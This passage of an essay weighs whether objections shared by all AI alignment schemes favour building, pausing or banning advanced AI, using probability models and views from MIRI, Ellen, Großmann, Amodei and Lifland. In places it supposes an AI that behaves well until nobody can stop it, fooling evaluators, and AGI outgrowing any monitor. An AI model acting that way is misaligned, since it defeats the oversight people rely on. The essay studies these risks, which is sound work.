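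The recommendation depends on estimates of correlation that are mostly guesses. Two schemes may look different because one uses debate and the other edits a model's internal activity, yet both may depend on the same mistaken idea of what honesty looks like. Variety is also easy to overvalue. A scheme that works 1% of the time, independently of everything else, would raise A's 0.36 by less than one percentage point, so it would be worth including only if it took very few resources. If an objection applies to every possible scheme, no scheme like E exists.

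### Matching the response to the scope

An objection that applies only to the alignment schemes known today is a reason to look for unfamiliar ones, and to prefer schemes that don't all fail in the same circumstances. Developing yet another variation on human feedback is then a poor use of research effort, even if it works slightly better than the last one.

If an objection applies to a class of schemes, the first thing to try is usually a scheme outside that class, because the critic has already identified the feature to avoid. If every scheme outside the class is too weak or too expensive to use, researchers do better to work on the problem the feature causes, as Wentworth would, since solving it would benefit every scheme in the class.

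If the objection covers every possible scheme, new or more varied schemes cannot escape it. Working on the obstacle itself makes sense if it might be solved in time, though some of this research would pay off only if a pause allowed enough time to finish it. If the obstacle is certainly insoluble, research on schemes can help only if the critic is wrong that the obstacle exists. In that case, ordinary work on A is as useful as ever. Someone with no talent for the deeper problem can reasonably continue that work while keeping the discount of 1 − u in mind.

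An experiment is most useful when people disagree about whether the obstacle exists or how widely it applies, and when someone would act differently depending on the result. It can also show that the objection applies less widely than people thought, which makes the less demanding responses possible again.

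## When a shared objection supports delaying or not building

Some shared obstacles may take longer to solve than developers are willing to wait, and some may have no solution. Critics who believe this often recommend ways of reducing AI risk that don't depend on an alignment scheme working. These include delaying the most powerful systems, never building them, building only narrower ones, or relying on laws and other institutions to limit the damage.

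An objection to every alignment scheme supports an alternative only if the alternative avoids that objection and doesn't face another that is equally strong. People often leave out this premise. In the example of schemes A, B and C, the objection lowers the value of building with A from 0.45 to 0.36, below the 0.40 value of not building. But not building is worth 0.40 only if everybody obeys the ban. Suppose a ban has a 70% chance of holding, and that if it collapses, people build in a hurry with only a 25% chance of success. The ban is then worth 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.355, slightly less than building with A straight away, even though the objection to alignment still applies.

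### Objections to the alternatives

Objections to alignment schemes don't apply to a ban while it holds, because nobody is relying on a scheme. A delay avoids a shared objection only if researchers use the time to solve the underlying problem. Building narrower systems may avoid the objection if the problem affects only AI that is generally capable or pursues goals of its own.

Institutional safeguards are often more vulnerable to a shared objection than they look. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Suppose the shared objection is that a dangerous system would behave well until nobody could stop it. The evaluators would then see the same good behavior as the developers and miss the same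 problem. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports these proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that they would have to make contested judgment calls.

Political plans also face general objections. In his 2022 review, Soares imagined another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, suggesting that the teams building AGI agree not to race or cut corners. Soares answered that it had been too late for this since about late 2015. He was just as doubtful about global coordination and regulation by a major government, though he endorsed attempts to prove him wrong. He suggested practicing on pandemic preparedness, since the world had just had a pandemic as a warning. Even a successful alliance would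 need leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones, and he expected officials to be unable to recognize a real solution. The alliance would also have to make the world safe before somebody outside it ended the world, and he expected the cost of building an unaligned AGI to fall every year.

These objections apply to every coordination plan, so they don't help in choosing between a treaty and a deal among companies. They also can't show that technical work is more promising than politics, because Soares found fault with nearly every technical plan in the same review. He concluded that "in real life we're still going to need technical solutions", but that conclusion depends on comparing how likely technical and political plans are to fail.

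The objections also weigh more heavily against some alternatives than others. If officials can't recognize a real solution, that is a serious problem for a pause that ends when somebody announces one, but it hardly affects a permanent ban. The falling cost of building AI is a bigger problem for the ban, which has to hold even when a small group could afford to break it.

Narrower systems also leave their builders exposed to what others build. A country that builds only narrow AI is no safer if its neighbor builds general AI, unless the narrow systems can protect it. Soares expects general systems to get out of control before narrow ones can provide that protection. Scientist AI has the same weakness, since other developers may prefer something more capable.

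"Somebody else will go ahead anyway" is itself close to a universal objection. It even applies to alignment schemes, since a reckless developer can ignore a good scheme as easily as a treaty. But it has less force against a scheme that requires little sacrifice than against a ban, because developers have little reason to refuse such a scheme, whereas a ban requires them to give up something they badly want.

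### Delay or permanent abstention

A shared objection favors delaying if it covers only the schemes known today, because researchers may find a better one during a pause. If it covers every possible scheme and the obstacle can't be removed, waiting doesn't improve the odds, so the objection favors never building.

Suppose that a pause has a 70% chance of holding, and that people build with scheme A afterwards. Without a pause, A succeeds with probability 0.36. If the pause holds and researchers use the time to cut u, the probability of an unsolved shared obstacle, from 0.40 to 0.20, A's chance rises to 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The overall chance of success is then

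0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.36 ≈ 0.44.

If the obstacle is permanent, A's chance is 0.36 whether or not the pause holds. A failed pause could also lower the chance of success, for example by handing the lead to less careful developers. The last row of the table uses an assumed value of 0.25 for that case.

| | Time cuts u to 0.20 | The obstacle is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Build with A now | 0.36 | 0.36 |
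| Pause, and failure does no harm | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Pause, and failure does harm | 0.41 | 0.33 |

If a failed pause does no harm, trying one is never worse than building now. If a failed pause does harm, pausing is worthwhile only if researchers can reduce u below about 0.32. Someone who doesn't know whether the obstacle is permanent should favor this riskier pause if there is more than about a 39% chance that the extra time would help as much as the table assumes.

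These figures cover only the chance of success when people do build. They leave out the harms and benefits of the delay itself, such as the deaths of people whom earlier medical advances would have saved, and the extra years everyone gets before a catastrophe that would have happened anyway.

They also assume that people will eventually build. If the obstacle is permanent, people can extend the pause into a ban, but a ban has to last much longer. An agreement with a 3.5% chance of collapsing each year has a 70% chance of lasting ten years and only about a 3% chance of lasting a century. A permanent ban therefore needs much stronger enforcement than a pause, even if the two look the same in the first year.

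Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the same distinction. It describes scenarios ranging from ones in which existing techniques are nearly sufficient to ones in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. In the unsolvable case, Anthropic wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Its job would be to show that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, people might instead focus on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

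### Stopping until researchers solve alignment

MIRI wants AI development to halt now, and says on its website that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop it altogether "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Its reason, given in a blog post (MIRI, 2026), is that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever built it. This is an objection to present methods, so it does not rule out better ones.

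In 2024, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected this to be difficult but considered it "the most viable path". Soares, now MIRI's president, had written in 2022 that global coordination wasn't achievable.

MIRI could have changed course without becoming much more hopeful about politics, because a campaign that will probably fail can still be the better choice when building is even less likely to succeed. Suppose u is 0.95, so A has only a 3% chance of success. A campaign for a ban with a 10% chance of working is then worth 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.067, more than twice as much as building with A. Even if a failed campaign reduced A's chance to zero, the attempt would be worth 0.04, which is still more than the 0.03 from building with A.

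Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier reports that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. When she wrote it, companies were using tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. She adds that more mainstream AI safety organizations think such policies are impossible to carry out and would wreck the world economy if governments tried.

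MIRI's researchers have also proposed a treaty that keeps some of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities but let people go on using current, safe applications. People would then give up less by waiting, but somebody could still break the agreement.

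Collier objects that the book's chip limits depend on the assumption that one system will improve itself very quickly until no other system can monitor or counter it. Humanity would then get only one attempt at alignment. If progress is continuous, she argues, people will have more than one attempt and can learn from earlier systems. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. If Collier is right, u is lower than he thinks, and a risky attempt at a ban is harder to justify.

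According to the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill objected to the ban itself, calling it extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful. If the leading companies stopped, others could catch up, and more companies might be racing if work resumed before anybody had solved alignment. That is one way a failed pause could lower A's chance to 0.25. MacAskill also recalled failing to interest someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, because this person equated AI safety with stopping AI and was sure that would never happen.

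MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the definition. He recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI self-improvement. One commenter asked how these measures would add up to several decades of delay or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and why they didn't include proposing a plan that would work.

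The disagreement is only partly about the size of the risk. MacAskill pointed out that someone could consistently put the risk at 10% and still think only a global moratorium would reduce it, though he didn't know anyone who held that view. He found no argument that everything else is insufficient, including safety work that people might do with the help of advanced AI or in time gained through deals with it. MIRI needs that argument to justify making a ban the priority. A high estimate of u shows that the alignment schemes are poor, but it doesn't show that every other measure is useless.

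### Never building it

Remmelt Ellen thinks that no method could keep an AGI safe indefinitely, so there would be no point in waiting for such a method. In his account, an AGI would keep learning new code and connecting new hardware, and these would interact with the world in more ways than any monitor could model. Versions of the code and hardware whose effects happened to help them survive and spread would become more common, whatever their designers had intended. The hardware also works well in conditions very different from those people need, so he expects the world to become uninhabitable for humans over time.

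If this is right, a pause gains nothing, and the only safe policy is never to build an AGI. Many of Ellen's reasons are limits on what anyone can measure, simulate or prove about such a system. Like the impossibility theorems, they count against a guarantee of safety, but they don't show how likely a disaster is. Ellen's argument about which versions survive matters more because it is meant to show that things would go wrong, not just that nobody could rule it out. It still needs an estimate of how strong that selection would be compared with people's efforts to correct it.

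Ellen addresses the missing premise. When he and others suggested stopping AI development, people in the alignment community tended to reply that nobody could overcome the economic forces behind it. He answered that humans share an evolutionary history and bodily needs, so they should find it easier to agree with each other than to build permanent alignment into alien machines that can change themselves. Some researchers worry that a few reckless people would break a ban. Ellen replied that if people can't coordinate with each other, they certainly can't force a vast network of self-learning machines to stay coordinated.

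The friend he was writing to had a good answer. If researchers make alignment cheap enough, everyone has a reason to use it, and nobody needs to coordinate. Ellen denied that everyone could accept a single solution, since people in different places disagree about what is valuable. That objection may hold for aligning an AI with everyone's values, but it is less convincing for a narrower aim, such as building an AI that lets its operators switch it off.

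Ellen requires alignment to last forever, but a permanent ban would have to last just as long. Alignment may get harder to maintain as a system changes, and a ban gets harder to enforce as computing power becomes cheaper. The chance of recovery favors Ellen. A broken ban is often repairable, since inspectors may discover a secret project before it finishes, but a failure of alignment in a sufficiently powerful system might be final.

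### Strengthening institutions without waiting

The researcher Gerrit Großmann accepts an objection nearly as broad as Ellen's but draws a much milder conclusion. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, he argues that human values don't provide a single fixed target, and that nobody can guarantee a system will meet even a well-defined target in every situation. He adds that a society full of aligned systems could still suffer serious harm. He criticizes MIRI for treating alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all, after which development can safely resume. If alignment can't be solved that way, halting development until it is solved would mean halting it permanently.

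Großmann wants developers and institutions to monitor AI's effects on society and adapt quickly when something goes wrong, with alignment as one of several ways to control risk. He doesn't call for a ban, and he warns that waiting for a solution that may never come would delay measures people already need.

Some of his examples support this well. A small hacking group might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. An aligned AI could explain the software's design and help interpret its logs. Each kind of help is permissible, but together they might make the attack possible. In another example, a police department sends more officers to one area, and they observe more crime there. A program that learns from their reports then sends even more officers to the same area. Making the AI better at following instructions would not prevent either outcome.

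Aligned models may also behave worse in groups. Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow a set of ethical principles. Organizations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but did worse on the ethical criteria. He acknowledges that experiments like this don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

However, several of Großmann's objections also apply to institutions. Lawmakers have to choose between conflicting values, just as AI developers do. Großmann stresses that it is hard to predict the effects of interventions in a complex society, which include new laws. He also says that institutions can create new risks as they adapt to AI.

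His proposal survives this because he expects institutions only to notice harm and respond to it, whereas he would expect a complete solution to alignment to guarantee that there won't be any. That is a reasonable standard when AI agents flood a public office with applications, because the office can change its rules. It is much less reassuring for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. Someone mainly worried about losing control of a powerful AI could therefore accept everything Großmann says about institutions and still want a pause.

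### If rivals will build anyway

Amodei says stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He also rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on who builds it and how. In the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called building too fast reckless, but thought that not building at all would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

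A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave numbers for this position. If you think AI has about an 80% chance of going well when you build it quickly, but only a 60% chance when any of your competitors does, then stopping on your own is a bad bet.

The same reasoning applies to the three schemes. If a developer who would use A stops alone and its rival carries on with C, the chance of success falls from 0.36 to 0.18. If everyone stopped, the outcome would be worth 0.40. The developer should therefore stop only if the chance that everyone else will follow is above about 82%. The shared objection makes a universal ban the best outcome, but the choice between A and C still matters to anyone who can't bring about a ban. Research that improves A or persuades a rival to adopt it therefore remains valuable.

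This argument is easy to abuse. Every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. A company may also make its rivals hurry by staying in the race. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can pull other companies toward safer practices. If competition makes everybody more careless, the 0.36 is too high. Researchers can also all keep working because each expects the others to continue. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that many researchers expected a catastrophe but thought that others would go on even if they quit their jobs.

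In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that this would work only internationally and that implementing it badly could make things worse.

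Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This answers part of the objection about rivals, because it doesn't require anyone to hold back forever while others go ahead. Someone would also have to keep improving the best available alignment scheme in case the talks failed. The plan's weak point is deciding when the talks have failed, since companies that want to resume will be tempted to say so early.

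Anthropic's promise to stop has a similar weakness. In 2023, Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that people should act as though they might be in such a scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. By that standard, the company needs evidence about systems more powerful than those it has tested, not just a belief that safe AI is possible. It also has a commercial interest in finding that evidence convincing.

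### How much delay is on offer

Anthropic has nevertheless agreed to some delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei announced in November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first stage in which it learns from data, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security against theft of the model. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

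The AI Futures Project modeled the effect of Anthropic's pause and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research and development continues. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was just a natural gap between models, which Anthropic would have spent on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic were presenting a routine gap as a pause.

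Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the following estimates for the three measures, assuming that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout the coming acceleration:

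| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

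In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to about 50. He thinks the driver needs to stop the car, and after reading the new essay he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

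The benefit of each delay depends on how quickly research reduces u. Suppose ten years of work would lower u from 0.40 to 0.20 at a steady pace. A three-day delay would then lower it by less than 0.02 percentage points. A delay of 126 days would lower it by about 0.7 points, which raises A's chance of success by about 0.4 points. Amodei has said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At this pace, two years would lower u by only four points, so his claim requires much faster research, perhaps because AI does most of it. Lifland doubts that, even with AI's help, researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

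The six-week delay may do more good by improving the next model than by postponing danger. If the extra work adds one percentage point to q, A's chance of success without a shared obstacle, then A's chance of success after accounting for the objection rises by 0.6 of a point. That is a larger gain than the 126-day delay would achieve by reducing u, but A's overall chance would still be only about 0.37.
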